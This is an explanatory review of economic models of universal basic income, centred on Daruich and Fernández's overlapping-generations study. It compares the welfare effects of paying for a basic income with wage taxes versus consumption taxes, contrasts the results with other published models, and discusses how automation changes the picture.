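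The stock market doesn't respond in one steady direction. In Weston's formulas, the interest rate and the extra return that investors demand for taking risk depend on how fast total income grows, how much it fluctuates and how much people work. A basic income changes how strongly hours respond to wages, and this response can rise over one range and fall over another. In an example with two people who keep 70% of their earnings, share 20% and lose 10% to waste, the interest rate and the reward for risk each rise over some ranges of q and fall over others.

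These results are of little use for judging how a basic income affects investment. The model has no firms that buy machines, and the number of shares is fixed, so a basic income can change the price of a share but not the amount of capital that workers use.

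## Adding capital, children's skills and future generations

Households in Chang and colleagues' model live forever, so they don't decide how much to spend on a child or whether to go to college. Daruich and Fernández add both decisions in an overlapping generations model, in which people are born, work, retire and die, and different ages live side by side. They find that someone about to be born into the long-run economy with a basic income would give up about 22% of lifetime consumption to be born into the one without it, compared with the 0.27% loss Chang and colleagues found for a payment of roughly similar size.

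The study appeared in the American Economic Review in 2024. The August 2022 revision gives the main results in detail, and the figures in the published appendix differ from those by at most about one percentage point.

### A lifetime in the model

People live for 80 years, in twenty periods of four years each. A child lives with one parent until the age of 16, and in each period the parent decides how much to spend on the child's skills. With a single kind of skill, the equation for a child's progress would be

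θ′ = [a·θ^φ + b·P^φ + d·I^φ]^(1/φ) · e^ν.

Here θ is the child's skill now, θ′ is the skill four years later, P is the parent's own skill, I is the parent's spending and ν is luck. The weights a, b and d set how much each part matters, and φ sets how well spending can make up for low skill. The full version has one equation for cognitive skills and another for other skills, with values that other researchers estimated from data on American children. For cognitive skills, the weight on spending is 0.161 in a child's first years and 0.044 in the early teens, so spending helps most when children are young.

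When the child turns 16, the parent can give them money, but 44% of children get nothing. The child then chooses between work and four years of college. College costs $6,588 a year (all amounts in the study are in 2000 dollars) and takes 30 hours of study a week. Students can pay with the parent's gift, a part-time job or a loan of up to $23,000. Graduates earn about 1.8 times as much as other workers, but people differ in how much they dislike studying, and less skilled people dislike it more.

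Adults then choose their hours and savings until they retire at 64. Their wages change at random, as in the Aiyagari model, and each worker also faces a small chance of earning nothing for four years. Among people aged 36, 0.04% are in this state, compared with 1.7% of those aged 60. Adults have a child at 28 and care about the child's welfare, which includes the grandchild's. Each generation's welfare counts for about 37% as much as the one before it, after allowing for the 28 years between them.

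### The payment and the tax

In the model, a worker with earnings y takes home

λ·y^(1 − τ) + ω.

Earnings are in units of $28,312, the average for a 48-year-old without a degree. The parameter τ, set at 0.18, makes tax rates rise with income, and λ sets the overall level of tax, so a lower λ raises taxes for everyone. The lump sum ω is $1,632 a year and represents existing support for people with no earnings.

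The reform adds $8,000 a year (about $1,000 a month in 2020 dollars) to ω for everybody aged 16 to 79. The government cannot borrow, so it lowers λ in every period until its budget balances. The tax rates on savings income (36%) and consumption (5%) stay the same, as does the dollar amount of all other public spending.

In the appendix to the published article, Daruich and Fernández report that λ eventually falls by 53.7%, from 0.82 to 0.38. The table shows how this affects a worker whose earnings do not change.

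| Yearly earnings | Take-home pay before | Take-home pay in the long run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $11,500 | $14,200 | +$2,700 |
| $28,300 | $24,800 | $20,400 | −$4,500 |
| $60,000 | $44,600 | $29,500 | −$15,100 |

Break-even earnings are about $16,500, less than half of average income. In the simple arithmetic of a flat tax on all income, the break-even income equals the average. It is much lower here because the extra tax applies only to wages and pensions, and the government also has to replace the revenue it loses when the economy shrinks.

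The payments cost 18% of GDP, since 80% of the population receives $8,000 and GDP is $35,639 per person. Wages make up two-thirds of GDP, so the tax rate on them would have to rise by about 27 percentage points if people didn't change their behaviour. In the model, the average marginal tax rate on labour income rises by 28.6 points immediately and by another 6.1 points over the following decades. It ends at about 67%, up from 32.5% before the reform, so a typical worker keeps 33 cents of an extra dollar instead of 67.

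### The long-run losses

| | At the start, or for the first children born after it | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Average marginal tax on labour income | +28.6 points | +34.7 points |
| Parents' spending on children's skills | −5.9% | −11.5% |
| Parents' gifts to children at 16 | −30.1% | −32.2% |
| Inequality of after-tax income (variance of logs) | −48% | −50.5% |
| Welfare of a newborn | −12.8% | −22.3% |

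Hours of work fall by 21.3% in the long run, the capital stock by 26.9% and GDP by 19.9%. A hand calculation can check whether these figures fit together. With a capital share of one-third, the output equation of the Aiyagari model becomes

Y = K^(1/3)·L^(2/3).

Capital falls to 0.731 of its old level. The cube root of 0.731 is 0.90, so the loss of capital alone lowers output by about 10%. Output falls to 0.801 of its old level, so labour contributes a factor of 0.801/0.90, or 0.89, which means L falls by about 16%. Capital and labour therefore each explain about half of the fall in GDP. L falls by less than hours do because the most productive workers cut their hours least. College graduates work 16.7% less and other workers 23.4% less.

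Wages depend on capital per unit of labour. The same figures imply that the average wage falls by 1 − (0.731/0.84)^(1/3), or about 4.5%. This is slightly more than the falls Daruich and Fernández report, which are 3.5% for workers without a degree and 4.2% for graduates. The published appendix has slightly smaller falls in capital (25.8%) and GDP (19.5%), which imply that the average wage falls by 4.0%, in line with the reported falls.

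The paper's estimate that the payments would cost 28% of the smaller GDP in the long run is too high, because it counts payments to children under 16, who receive nothing. The correct figure is 22%.

The reform substantially reduces inequality. The share of adults who receive more from the labour tax system than they pay into it rises from 19.5% to 35.9%. Children whose parents give them nothing become more likely to go to college, which suggests the payment eases a shortage of cash at 16, when they make that choice. The chance that a child born to parents in the poorest fifth leaves that fifth rises from 66.1% to 69.1%.

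But adults' welfare falls by 6.0% on average, and only 26.5% of adults would favour the reform. Average welfare rises by 1.7% for the quarter of adults with the lowest cognitive skills, but falls by 6.1% for the middle half and 13.2% for the top quarter. College graduates lose 11.9% on average and other adults lose 3.1%. Losses vary much less by wealth, from 5.6% to 6.6% across the groups.

### From free money to a national programme

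Daruich and Fernández rebuild the result in four steps. First, they give the payment to a single cohort, people born in the same four-year period, without raising any tax to fund it. Second, they tax that cohort to fund its own payments. Third, they extend the payment and the tax to everyone but hold wages and interest rates fixed. Fourth, they let wages and interest rates adjust.

| | Hours worked | Spending on children's skills | Welfare of adults who receive it | Welfare of the next or later generations |
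|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cohort, no tax | −9.6% | +6.7% | +27.3% | +8.4% |
| One cohort, taxed to pay for it | −17.1% | −3.2% | −4.0% | −5.7% |
| Everyone, fixed wages and interest rates | −20.4% | −14.2% | −7.4% | −28.6% |
| Everyone, full equilibrium | −21.3% | −11.5% | −6.0% | −22.3% |

The untaxed cohort resembles the people in a cash pilot. They work less, invest more in their children and give them 57% more money at age 16. A researcher who studied only these families would conclude that a basic income helps the next generation.

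Taxing the cohort reverses almost all of this and cuts its gifts to children by about half. The comparison slightly overstates the harm because the cohort has to fund its own payments in every period, including its twenties, when wages are low. In a national programme, people pay less tax when young and more in middle age.

The losses grow most when the programme covers everybody permanently. With prices fixed, household savings fall by 58% in the long run, partly because a guaranteed income makes a reserve less necessary. Revenue from the tax on savings income also falls, so the tax on wages has to rise again, leaving parents with less to spend on their children. When prices adjust, the interest rate rises as capital becomes scarcer, which encourages people to save. Capital then falls by only 27%, and the welfare losses are about a fifth smaller. In this model, studying individual households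 without accounting for price changes would therefore make a basic income seem worse than it is, unless the study looked at households chosen for a pilot.

### What skills and capital contribute

A high tax on wages makes skills less valuable. If better reading raises a child's adult earnings by $1,000 a year, the child keeps about $670 of that before the reform and $330 after it. Spending on children's skills therefore brings about half the return, and many parents are also poorer, so they spend less. The cuts are largest in the middle of the income distribution, and their effects grow over generations because less skilled parents raise less skilled children.

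To measure how much the link between parents' spending and children's skills matters, Daruich and Fernández solve the model again without it. Each child draws skills at random from the old distribution among children whose parents had the same education and skill, whatever the parents spend. In a separate version, they hold the capital stock and the interest rate at their old levels, though households can still save and borrow.

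| | Adults at the reform | People born in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | −6.0% | −22.3% |
| Skills fixed | −5.9% | −12.6% |
| Capital fixed | +2.4% | −4.2% |
| Both fixed | +2.7% | −0.8% |

Holding skills fixed makes almost no difference to people who are already adults, since their own skills are complete, but it removes more than 40% of the long-run loss. Holding capital fixed turns the adults' loss into a gain. Tax revenue from savings no longer falls, so the tax on wages rises less, and wages rise by 4% to 5% because there is more capital for each hour of work.

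The skill effect is surprisingly large, given that workers' average productivity falls by only 1.3% in the main model. Part of the reason seems to be that people in the model dislike studying, and dislike it more when their skills are lower. This dislike reduces welfare just as lost consumption does. By a rough calculation from the model's parameter values, lower skills make college more unpleasant by about 1.3 units of welfare for each student. About a third of people attend, so the average loss across everyone is about 0.4 units, equivalent to losing roughly 4% of consumption for life. That would be over a third of the skill effect. Daruich and Fernández include the dislike because differences in income cannot fully explain why graduates' children go to college so much more often. It helps the model match who goes to college, but it is weak evidence of how unhappy studying makes people.

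The fixed-capital version is also unrealistic. With the same machines and less labour, capital would earn about 8% less before depreciation, yet savers in the model still receive the old interest rate. Real investors would move some of their money elsewhere, and wages would rise less. Capital therefore probably contributes less to the losses than the table suggests.

Daruich told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that funding high-quality early education, or giving cash to selected groups, would probably reduce inequality more than paying everyone. The high weight his study places on spending in a child's first years is consistent with this view, but the study does not compare either alternative with a basic income.

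### Conflict between generations

Hansak found that most living voters would support a basic income that most people would reject behind the veil of ignorance. Early drafts by Daruich and Fernández contained the same conflict. In their June 2020 abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The normative dynamic properties of UBI* (2020), a majority of adults, mainly older workers without a degree, would vote for the payment, while all future generations would prefer an economy without it. In their January 2021 draft, older people still gain, and younger and future generations lose up to 9%.

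In the August 2022 version, every generation loses on average. One reason the result changed is the size of the payment. The 2021 draft gave $11,000 to each household, or $5,500 for each adult in a couple, compared with $8,000 in the later version. The payment may not explain the whole difference, because other features changed too, including the retirement age and the time that parents spend with their children. The published article replaced the earlier version, in which the interests of old and young conflicted.

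The older version made sense because someone aged 60 pays the higher tax on wages for only a few years and receives the payment until death. This advantage is smaller in the 2022 model than it looks, because the tax formula treats pensions like wages. A retired person with a pension of $20,000 is about $1,400 a year worse off under the long-run tax. A government that exempted pensions would win over many older voters, but it would have to tax workers more.

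Age still matters in the later version, though the losses do not rise smoothly as people get younger. People aged 20 at the reform lose 8.0%, as many of them have just chosen college and the new tax reduces the value of their degrees. Those aged 16 lose 6.4%, because they already have their skills and their parents' gift and can still decide against college. Twelve-year-olds lose 8.9%, because they have most of their skills but will receive about a fifth less money from their parents. Children born at the reform lose 12.8%.

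Daruich and Fernández attribute the 6.4-point gap between the newborns and the 16-year-olds to what parents do, and a little under two-thirds of it to spending on skills. This attribution is approximate because the newborns also live through more years of high taxes. A different calculation also supports a large role for parents. If people in the long-run economy started adult life with the lower skills and gifts their parents gave them, but then lived under the old taxes and wages, they would still lose 10.6%, almost half of the total loss.

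### How strong the result is

The model's payment, 18% of GDP, is very large by current standards. Prices and output have grown since 2000, so it would now be about $21,000 a year for each adult, while paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about 10% of GDP in 2026. The losses also grow faster than the payment does. In a version where the basic income replaces the existing $1,632 lump sum, the net increase is $6,368, a fifth smaller, and the losses are about half as large, at 3.0% for adults and 12.3% for people born in the long run. The model's results are therefore much weaker evidence against the payments most Americans have in mind than the headline figure suggests.

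Daruich and Fernández also test a payment of only $100 a year. In the 2022 revision, adults still lose 0.02% on average and people born in the long run lose 0.32%, so they conclude that the losses in their main experiment aren't due to its size. In the published appendix, the same payment produces no change for adults and a long-run loss of 0.03%. The long-run loss shrank by a factor of ten between versions even though the model's main results barely changed, so this test is too fragile to show that small payments do harm.

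How strongly work is assumed to respond to taxes matters even more. With a Frisch elasticity of one-third instead of 0.5, adults lose 2.1% instead of 6.0%, and people born in the long run lose 11.7% instead of 22.3%. Extending a straight line through these two results to the Swedish estimate of 0.15 would bring the long-run loss close to zero and give adults a gain, but this is a rough guide because the true relationship may be curved. The cash experiments leave open the disagreement about income and substitution effects, which is large enough to determine whether the losses are severe or slight.

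The model also has no foreign investors, so every fall in American savings reduces the capital that American firms use. In an open economy, foreigners could replace the missing savings, but the losses could still be large. The third step of the decomposition, with everyone covered and prices fixed, closely resembles a small open economy that taxes only its own residents' savings. Foreign capital keeps wages up, but residents own far less wealth and pay far less tax on it, and the long-run loss is 28.6%, higher than in the closed economy. The loss would be smaller if the government could also tax foreign investors' profits. Because the United States is large enough for its savings to affect world interest rates, the actual loss probably lies between the open and closed versions.

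The long-run loss is larger when parents care less about their children. Daruich and Fernández set the weight parents place on their children's welfare at 0.66, so that rich parents' children grow up to be as rich, on average, as they do in American data. When they lower it to 0.5, parents respond to the tax by cutting spending on skills by 21.5%, and the long-run loss grows to 32.2%. The loss for adults stays at 6.0% because their welfare now depends less on what happens to their children, so that figure doesn't reflect the extra harm to people not yet born.

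How much weight to give later generations is a moral question outside the model. The choice hardly matters in the main results, where adults and later generations both lose on average. It would matter in the version with fixed capital, where adults gain 2.4% and later generations lose 4.2%. In that version, someone would accept the reform only if they gave later generations less than about 36% of the total weight.

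The weights on rich and poor matter less than one might expect. Daruich and Fernández use a utilitarian measure, which weights everyone's welfare equally but already gives more value to an extra dollar if it goes to a poorer person. Among current adults, the lowest-skilled quarter would need about 83% of the total weight for their 1.7% gain to outweigh everyone else's losses. But skill is an imperfect guide to need. Someone who earns nothing for four years gains much more than this group's average, so a person who cared only about the very worst off could support the reform.

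The model omits some benefits of a basic income. Each period lasts four years, so the model treats someone who is out of work for six months as fully insured against the lost income, though this is when a monthly payment helps people with no savings. Daruich and Fernández try to allow for this by doubling the variance of wage shocks, which shrinks the losses to 3.6% for adults and 18.2% in the long run. Greater wage risk also made a basic income more attractive in Chang and colleagues' model, but the effect there was much larger.

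The model may also understate how much the payment would help poor children. Daruich and Fernández compare it with research by Dahl and Lochner on an American tax credit, in which $1,000 a year of extra family income raised children's test scores by 4.1% of a standard deviation, with a likely range of 1.5% to 6.7%. In the model, $1,000 raises cognitive skills by 1.1% to 2.8% of a standard deviation in families with incomes up to $30,000, which is at the bottom of that range or below it. The OpenResearch experiment points against a larger effect, since its parents spent more on their children without a substantial improvement in school results.

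Daruich and Fernández leave out effects on mental and physical health and say that a fuller evaluation should include them. In the OpenResearch experiment, the improvement in mental health lasted about a year, so it would not offset a loss of 22%. Better health in childhood could matter more, because it would raise earnings decades later and help pay for the programme, but the pilots are too short to show this.

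The harm in the main results comes largely from the heavy tax on work. When Daruich and Fernández fund the same $8,000 with a higher consumption tax instead, every cohort gains on average. Luduvice also finds a gain from $1,000 a month funded by a higher consumption tax, in a model where parents do not affect their children's skills.

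## Choosing the tax, and why published models disagree

In Daruich and Fernández's model, a basic income of $8,000 a year for each adult produces a long-run loss of 22.3% when a higher tax on wages pays for it, but the same basic income produces a long-run gain of 7.0% when a higher tax on consumption pays for it. Much of the disagreement between published models comes from choices like this one, and from assumptions about capital, children and existing benefits.

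### What each tax discourages

A flat tax on wages reduces the reward for working an extra hour and for learning a skill that raises pay. A progressive tax, whose rates rise with income, takes a larger share of a worker's next dollar (the marginal rate) than of the average dollar, so it discourages work more than a flat tax that raises the same revenue. In Daruich and Fernández's model, replacing the progressive wage tax with a flat one, without any basic income, would cut the average marginal rate by 5.6 percentage points immediately and by 6.8 points in the long run.

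If the government made that change and also paid the $8,000, the long-run loss would be 15.9% instead of 22.3%, and capital would fall by 10.9% instead of 26.9%. But people who are already adults would lose 6.1% on average under the flat tax, and only 14.7% of them would favour the reform, compared with 26.5% under the progressive tax. The richest 0.1% would increase their share of all wealth by 16 percentage points, whereas their share would fall by 5 points under the progressive tax.

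A consumption tax also discourages work. For someone who spends everything they earn, a consumption tax of 25% has the same effect as a wage tax of 20%, because $50,000 of wages buys $40,000 of goods either way. If τc is the consumption tax rate and there are no other taxes, the best choice of hours in the Aiyagari model satisfies

B·h^(1/γ) = w·x / [(1 + τc)·c].

The condition for saving, however, loses its tax term and becomes

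1/c = β·(1 + r)·E[1/c′].

A constant consumption tax raises prices by the same proportion this year and next year, so it doesn't make saving less attractive. People also pay part of it in retirement rather than during their working lives, so they hold more savings until then, which gives firms more capital.

A consumption tax differs from a wage tax mainly because it falls on existing wealth. Daruich and Fernández's basic income requires immediately raising the consumption tax from 5% to 41%, which cuts what $100,000 in savings can buy from $95,200 of goods to $70,900. If the increase is a surprise, savers cannot avoid this loss, so taxing existing wealth this way raises money without discouraging work. Older people hold most of this wealth. The $8,000 annual payment buys about $5,700 of goods after the tax, so it would take a little over four years to make up the loss on $100,000 in savings.

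Consumption taxes usually take a larger share of income from the poor, who spend most of what they have. Conesa, Li and Li (2020), in *Universal Basic Income and Progressive Consumption Taxes*, try to avoid this by allowing a different tax rate for basic goods such as food eaten at home, rent, utilities and health care. In American survey data, these goods make up 54.5% of spending for the poorest 1% of households and 18.8% for the richest 1%. A lower rate on basics therefore works somewhat like a progressive income tax, though it also encourages people to buy more of them.

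A tax on income from capital discourages saving. At a return of 5%, a dollar saved at 35 grows to $4.32 by age 65, but to only $2.43 if the government takes 40% of the return every year. Workers pay part of this tax too, because they end up with fewer machines to work with. Luduvice simulates a basic income that replaces means-tested benefits and costs about twice as much as they do. Wages per unit of labour fall by 0.2% if a higher wage tax pays for it, and by 3.2% if a higher tax on investment income does. Average welfare rises by 4.7% with the wage tax and 4.6% with the investment income tax.

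Borrowing postpones the tax, and government bonds draw household savings away from firms. Daruich and Fernández rule out borrowing because a government that ran a deficit might make people better off even without a basic income, and the model's estimate of the payment's effect would then include the effect of the borrowing.

### Removing existing programmes

A government could also pay for a basic income by scrapping means-tested benefits. Conesa and colleagues find that this would lower welfare for most households if total spending stayed the same. Each working-age household would receive just under $2,500 a year, and money would move from the poor to the rich. If the government also switched to a progressive consumption tax, output would rise, low-skilled households would lose less and high-skilled households would gain moderately.

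Luduvice simulates a similar reform and finds a gain. A universal payment replaces food assistance, tax credits for low earners, cash welfare and income support for poor pensioners, at the same total cost. Output rises by 13.6% and capital by 15.1%. A newborn in the long-run economy who does not yet know their circumstances gains 2.8% of lifetime consumption. Households without children gain 4.2%, but those with children lose 1.3%, because the old benefits paid them more and the new payment is the same for every household.

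Much of the difference between the two results comes from how the models represent the decision to take a job. Luduvice includes a fixed cost of having a job, similar to commuting, so a few hours of work a week earn almost nothing. Means-tested benefits then keep some people out of work, and replacing them raises the share of people with a job from 78% to 90%. When Luduvice removes the fixed cost and refits the model, the same reform lowers welfare by 1.0%. Conesa and colleagues' model has no such cost, so it makes sense that they also find a loss.

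The 12-point rise in employment across the whole population looks too large. The Paycheck Plus tax credit raised employment by two to three percentage points at best, and Finland's basic income experiment had no effect on it in the first year. The rise would need a much stronger response than either experiment produced, so the 2.8% gain is probably too optimistic.

In Luduvice's model, removing only part of a means test can also do harm. Many American programmes refuse people whose savings exceed a limit, which discourages poor families from saving. But if the government dropped only these limits, wealthier households would claim benefits, employment would fall to 67%, and welfare would fall by 7.3%.

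Supporters of basic income also expect it to save on administration, since nobody would have to check claims. Daruich and Fernández calculated how large these savings would have to be to offset the harm from the tax on wages. Neither eliminating all the administrative costs of the main transfer programmes nor dismissing every civilian federal employee would be enough. Current adults would gain on average only if the government saved a quarter of the cost of all public employees, including teachers and police officers, and future generations would gain only if it saved half.

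### The main models side by side

Three other studies show how much results can differ. According to Luduvice, Martin Lopez-Daneri found in 2016 that the best negative income tax for the United States would combine a 22% tax rate with a payment worth 11% of GDP, and would raise welfare by 2.1%.

In *Rethinking the Welfare State*, Guner, Kaygusuz and Ventura (2023) find that a universal basic income does not improve on the current American system, but that a payment to every person combined with a proportional tax can. They call this second reform a negative income tax, although it also pays everyone. The gain was only 0.06% in their 2021 draft, according to Daruich and Fernández.

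In *Investment-Specific Technological Change and Universal Basic Income in the U.S.*, Vedor (2022) finds that the best basic income is only 0.5% of GDP per person, or a little under $300 a year.

| Study | Payment | Tax | Capital | Period | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopez-Daneri, 2016 | 11% of GDP | 22% on income | Open economy, fixed interest rate | With transition | +2.1% |
| Luduvice, small | Same cost as the benefits it replaces | Consumption | Closed economy | Both | +2.8% in the long run, +2.0% at the start |
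| Luduvice, large | $12,000 per household | Consumption | Closed economy | Both | +3.9% in the long run, +4.3% at the start |
| Conesa and colleagues, 2020 | $10,000 to $20,000 per household | Progressive consumption | Closed economy | Long run | Gains for both high- and low-skilled households |
| Conesa and colleagues, 2020 | $25,000 per household | Progressive consumption | Closed economy | With transition | 23.5% of current households gain |
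| Guner and colleagues | Payment per person | Flat tax | Fixed interest rate | Long run | Small gain |
| Vedor | 0.5% of GDP per person | Progressive, on wages | Closed economy | Long run | Larger payments leave all four types of worker worse off |
| Daruich and Fernández, 2022 | $8,000 per adult | Progressive, on wages | Closed economy | Both | −22.3% in the long run, −6.0% for current adults |
| Daruich and Fernández, 2022 | $8,000 per adult | Consumption | Closed economy | Both | +7.0% in the long run, +1.5% for current adults |

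### Why the results differ

Financing is the most obvious cause, but not the only one. Daruich and Fernández think that Luduvice finds gains mainly because a consumption tax pays for the basic income. This is less convincing for the small reform, which Luduvice also tested with other taxes. Welfare rises by 3.0% with either a higher wage tax or a higher tax on investment income, and by 2.8% with a higher consumption tax. At that size, what the payment replaces matters more than how the government funds it. Luduvice reports no such comparison for the $12,000 payment, which needs a much larger tax rise.

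A basic income funded by a wage tax doesn't always lower welfare. Luduvice reports that Rauh and Santos, using a model with unemployment, find that even a large basic income funded this way raises welfare if it replaces both means-tested benefits and unemployment insurance. Jaimovich and colleagues also model unemployment and the search for work, which most of the models in the table leave out.

Lower saving reduces both wages and the revenue from taxing savings. Guner and colleagues' 2021 draft and Lopez-Daneri's study both fix the interest rate, which Daruich and Fernández consider an important reason those studies find gains. But a fixed interest rate alone does not guarantee gains. When Daruich and Fernández fix wages and interest rates but let households' taxable wealth shrink, the long-run loss is larger than in their main result. When they instead fix the capital stock and the interest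 rate, the government keeps its revenue from taxing capital, wages rise, and the loss shrinks to 4.2%. In a model of an open economy, it therefore matters whether the government keeps its revenue from capital when residents save less.

The models by Luduvice, Conesa and colleagues, and Guner and colleagues leave out parents' investment in their children's skills. Doing the same in Daruich and Fernández's model removes more than 40% of the long-run loss. But a model can produce large losses without this investment. In Vedor's model, households choose an occupation once, at the start of their working lives, and don't invest in their children. Better technology raises wages only if households save enough for firms to buy new equipment. A higher wage tax reduces work and saving, so firms buy less equipment and wages fall in all four types of occupation. As a result, the best payment is tiny,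 even though a larger one would reduce inequality by around 3.5%.

The models also differ in how much risk households face. In Chang and colleagues' model, the best tax rate rises from 8% to 30% when wage shocks last longer, so two modellers who chose the same type of tax could still recommend very different payments.

### The consumption tax without the basic income

Daruich and Fernández also tested raising the consumption tax by the 38 percentage points that the basic income needs in the long run, but using the money to cut the tax on wages instead of paying everyone $8,000. They had done the same test in their January 2021 draft, where the basic income was $5,500 per adult and the consumption tax rose by 25 points.

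| | Current adults | People born in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 2022: basic income and consumption tax | +1.5% | +7.0% |
| 2022: consumption tax and lower wage tax | +2.8% | +14.4% |
| 2021: basic income and consumption tax | −1.0% | +0.5% |
| 2021: consumption tax and lower wage tax | −2.8% | +5.9% |

In both versions, people born in the long run would gain more without the basic income. Daruich and Fernández conclude that the gains come from taxing consumption instead of wages, and that the payment itself reduces them. This is a serious problem for supporters who cite the 7.0% gain, because a government that could raise that much from consumption taxes could apparently do twice as much good by using the money to cut wage taxes.

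The 2021 and 2022 versions reach opposite results on whether the basic income helps current adults. In the 2021 version, it reduces their loss from the tax change from 2.8% to 1.0%. In the 2022 version, it makes them worse off. Among other changes, the 2022 version assumes a larger payment and a stronger response to the reward for work (a Frisch elasticity of one-half instead of one-third), which makes a cut in wage taxes more valuable. The finding that current adults would do better without the payment is therefore much less secure than the finding about later generations.

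By a rough calculation, the alternative to a basic income in this test is a very large wage subsidy. The extra revenue is worth about 18% of GDP, or 27% of all wages, but a worker earning $28,300 in this model currently pays only about 12% of that in labour tax, net of the small existing transfer. A tax cut worth 27% of wages would therefore leave many ordinary workers with more than their employers pay them. When Daruich and Fernández instead abolish the wage tax for everyone, with no subsidy for low earners, the long-run gain is 8.3%, much closer to the 7.0% with a basic income.

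Someone who had lost their job to AI and used up their savings would pay more for food because of the higher consumption tax and, having no wages, would get nothing from the wage subsidy. Daruich and Fernández acknowledge that the version without a basic income makes people better off on average than the version with one, but not every person.

Supporters could answer the argument by showing that a basic income does better than the best other use of the same money when many people cannot find work. A model could test this by spending the revenue in turn on wage subsidies, payments to people without jobs and payments to everyone, and comparing welfare through the transition. Supporters could also argue that the alternative isn't politically feasible. A consumption tax of 43% would be far above the European Union's highest standard rate of value-added tax, 27%, and voters might accept it only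 in exchange for a visible payment. This is a reasonable argument for combining the two policies, but the welfare figures cannot support or refute it because it is about politics.

### Checks for a published welfare figure

1. **Find out what the payment can buy.** Luduvice's $12,000 goes to each household, so a couple receives half of what Andrew Yang promised. A consumption tax also shrinks the payment. At a tax of 43%, $8,000 buys about $5,600 of goods, compared with $7,600 at 5%. The two versions of Daruich and Fernández's basic income are therefore not equally generous, and part of the advantage of the consumption tax may come from paying people less.

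2. **Look for cuts in public spending.** In Luduvice's main results, government purchases and debt stay at a fixed share of output, so they fall when a large payment shrinks the economy. If households in a model get no direct benefit from public services, as is usual, the cut looks like free money. When Luduvice holds purchases and debt at their old levels, the long-run gain from the $12,000 payment falls from 3.9% to 0.4%.

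3. **Find out whose welfare the figure measures.** Luduvice's 4.3% gain at the start of the large reform is an average from which people just before and after retirement do not benefit. They lose because they have to spend their savings under the higher tax. Conesa and colleagues' 2020 paper recommended caution for the same reason, since the $25,000 payment that maximised the average gain helped fewer than a quarter of current households.

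4. **Read the latest version.** Conesa, Li and Li (2023), in *A quantitative evaluation of universal basic income*, is more pessimistic than the 2020 working paper. Every reform they consider hurts a huge majority of the households alive when it begins, and larger payments hurt them more. A consumption tax wastes less output than an income tax, but fewer people benefit from it. Someone who cites only the long-run gains from 2020 would give a misleading picture of their research.

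5. **Compare the model's people with real ones.** Someone who cannot find the model's employment response, or who finds one several times larger than in any experiment, should put little weight on the welfare figure. The same applies to saving, which in many models responds to a payment very differently from how the OpenResearch participants did.

6. **Check that the parts fit the total.** Luduvice reports that the large payment raises long-run welfare by 3.9% overall, but by 2.3% for low-ability households and 1.6% for high-ability ones. With the logarithmic preferences behind these figures, the overall gain should lie between the gains of the two groups. The breakdown must rest on a different calculation or contain an error, and until someone explains it, it is weak evidence about which group gains more.

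7. **Ask what the same tax would do without the payment.** A positive figure for a basic income and its tax together doesn't show that the payment helped. The study should also report the tax on its own, with the revenue going to the most useful alternative the modeller can find.

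## Putting automation into the model

Almost all the models described so far hold technology fixed, so they can't show whether automation makes a basic income more worthwhile. Economists have added automation in three main ways. They raise the chance that people lose their jobs, add a kind of capital that does the same work as routine workers, or split production into tasks and let machines take over a growing share of them.

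How a model represents automation determines whose wages fall. If automation raises the risk of job loss, it hurts the people who lose work and can raise everyone else's pay. If it is capital that replaces routine workers, it lowers their wages and raises those of professionals. If it lets machines take over more tasks, labour's share of income falls, but the average wage can rise or fall.

### A higher chance of losing work

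The January 2021 draft by Daruich and Fernández represents automation by making it more likely that a worker earns nothing for four years. Without automation, 3.3% of workers aged 16 to 40 lose their work in this way over the next 28 years. Daruich and Fernández raise that share to between 5% and 30%, the range of published forecasts of job losses from automation. Graduates face a 58% lower risk than other workers. The chance of finding work again doesn't change.

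On its own, this change would raise the wages of workers without degrees, because more of them would drop out of work and those who remained would be scarcer. Daruich and Fernández therefore give graduates' work a larger role in production, just enough to cancel that rise. They also raise productivity so that output would stay the same if nobody changed their behaviour. In the model, though, people save more and go to college more often. With 30% of jobs destroyed and no basic income, capital and the share of graduates each rise by 21% in the long run. Wages rise by 16% for workers without a degree and 7% for graduates. Because automation never lowers the pay of anyone who still has work, this version leaves out much of what people fear.

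Living adults still lose 7.6% of lifetime consumption on average, because they chose their education and savings for a safer economy. People born much later lose nothing, since they inherit the extra capital without saving for it.

The table shows what a basic income funded by a tax on wages adds in each of these economies.

| Jobs destroyed | Living adults, 2021 draft | Long run, 2021 draft | Living adults, 2022 revision | Long run, 2022 revision |
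|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra automation | +1.0% | −9.1% | −6.0% | −22.3% |
| 5% | +1.3% | −9.2% | −5.9% | −23.7% |
| 10% | +1.7% | −10.0% | −5.8% | −26.9% |
| 15% | +1.8% | −11.2% | −5.7% | −30.7% |
| 30% | +2.3% | −13.1% | – | – |

Without automation, the two versions give different results, partly because the 2022 payment is larger. In both, automation makes a basic income better for living adults and worse for later generations. With 30% of jobs destroyed, the payment makes up for less than a third of living adults' losses from automation.

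Daruich and Fernández write in the introduction to the 2022 revision that a riskier economy can reduce the losses from a basic income. The losses shrink for everyone only when the added risk is wider swings in wages, as in their test with doubled wage risk. Wider swings make insurance more valuable but leave average earnings, and so the tax base, roughly unchanged. Job destruction also makes insurance more valuable, but it removes taxpayers. With a basic income and 15% of jobs destroyed, the average marginal tax on wages rises by 41 percentage points, compared with 35 for a basic income alone and 1.5 for job destruction alone. Parents cut their spending on children's skills by 17% instead of 11.5%, which hurts people who are not yet born.

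Daruich and Fernández conclude in their 2021 draft that a basic income may be useful as a transitional policy for older people who had no chance to prepare. That is a sensible reading of the table, but they simulate only a permanent payment in the riskier economy. A temporary one might keep most of the gain for adults and avoid much of the later harm, if people believed it would end.

### Capital that replaces routine workers

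Many jobs in offices, factories and warehouses are routine, meaning they follow well-defined instructions. In *The Macroeconomics of Automation*, Jaimovich, Saporta-Eksten and colleagues (2021) traced what happened to Americans without a degree as these jobs disappeared. Between 1989 and 2017, the share of men without a degree who had routine jobs fell by 17%. The share who neither worked nor looked for work rose from 15.1% to 23.1%, and the share in manual service jobs such as cleaning rose from 11.1% to 14.3%.

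Their model separates routine labour R, manual service labour M and professional labour N. Firms also use automation capital X, such as computers and robots, and other capital K, such as buildings. With the paper's parameter values, output is approximately

Y = K^0.31 · M^0.08 · Q^0.61,

where

Q = [0.18·N^ς + 0.82·(X^ν + R^ν)^(ς/ν)]^(1/ς).

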